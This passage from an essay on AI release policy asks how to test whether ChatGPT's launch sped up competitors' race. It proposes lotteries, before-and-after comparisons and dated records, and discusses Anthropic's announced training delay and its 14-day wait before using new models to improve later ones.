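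A lottery would provide the best evidence. If far more organisations want a new model than OpenAI is ready to admit, OpenAI could choose at random among the suitable applicants and compare those it admits with those still waiting. This would require very little of OpenAI. It could have done this with GPT-3's long waiting list, but it reviewed applications individually, so the customers it admitted probably differed from those it kept waiting.

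### Could the critics be wrong?

Critics of early release have a similar problem. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, that people who worry about AI offer no standard argument or single text to respond to. They were writing about the claim that AI will destroy the world, but criticism of ChatGPT's launch can be just as hard to disprove. Critics can blame the race if Google tests its models less after the launch, and if Google tests them more, they can say it would have tested them more still without the launch.

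If the launch worsened the race, companies that ChatGPT threatened should have cut their testing by more than AI developers it didn't threaten, such as those making driverless cars or software for reading X-rays. Researchers could compare the two years before November 2022 with the two years after, measuring how long each company took to release a finished model and how often managers overruled reviewers. If both groups changed by the same amount, the launch probably didn't cause the change.

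Dated documents would help too. A Google plan from October 2022 to release a chatbot the following February, with the same reviews that Bard eventually got, would be strong evidence that ChatGPT's launch changed little at Google. Blake Lemoine's account of Google's plans would be much stronger evidence if a document supported it. For future launches, OpenAI could publish forecasts like those it commissioned before GPT-4, including estimates of how much the launch would speed up rivals, and let outsiders score them.

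Critics also assume that people would have made good use of a delay, but there is some evidence against this. Schools had 29 months between GPT-3's restricted release and ChatGPT's launch, yet ChatGPT still caught New York's schools off guard. Schools seem to have used little of that time to prepare.

Researchers benefited much more from those same months, when OpenAI learned how customers misused GPT-3 and developed InstructGPT. So critics have a stronger case for a delay to allow safety research than for one to benefit the public, unless someone also tells the public what is coming.

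Anthropic is now providing a test of what a delay can achieve. Landymore reports that Amodei delayed the initial training of the company's next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said this was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic could list what it intends to finish and let outsiders check in January whether it has. If security and alignment improve no more than they do in an ordinary six weeks, the delay will have achieved nothing.

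Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new frontier model to improve later ones. This is easier to judge because it will happen repeatedly. If nobody finds anything during a dozen of these waits that changes what Anthropic does next, the critics should accept that a 14-day wait does little good. If they think a longer wait would do more, they should say how long it should be and what they expect people to find.
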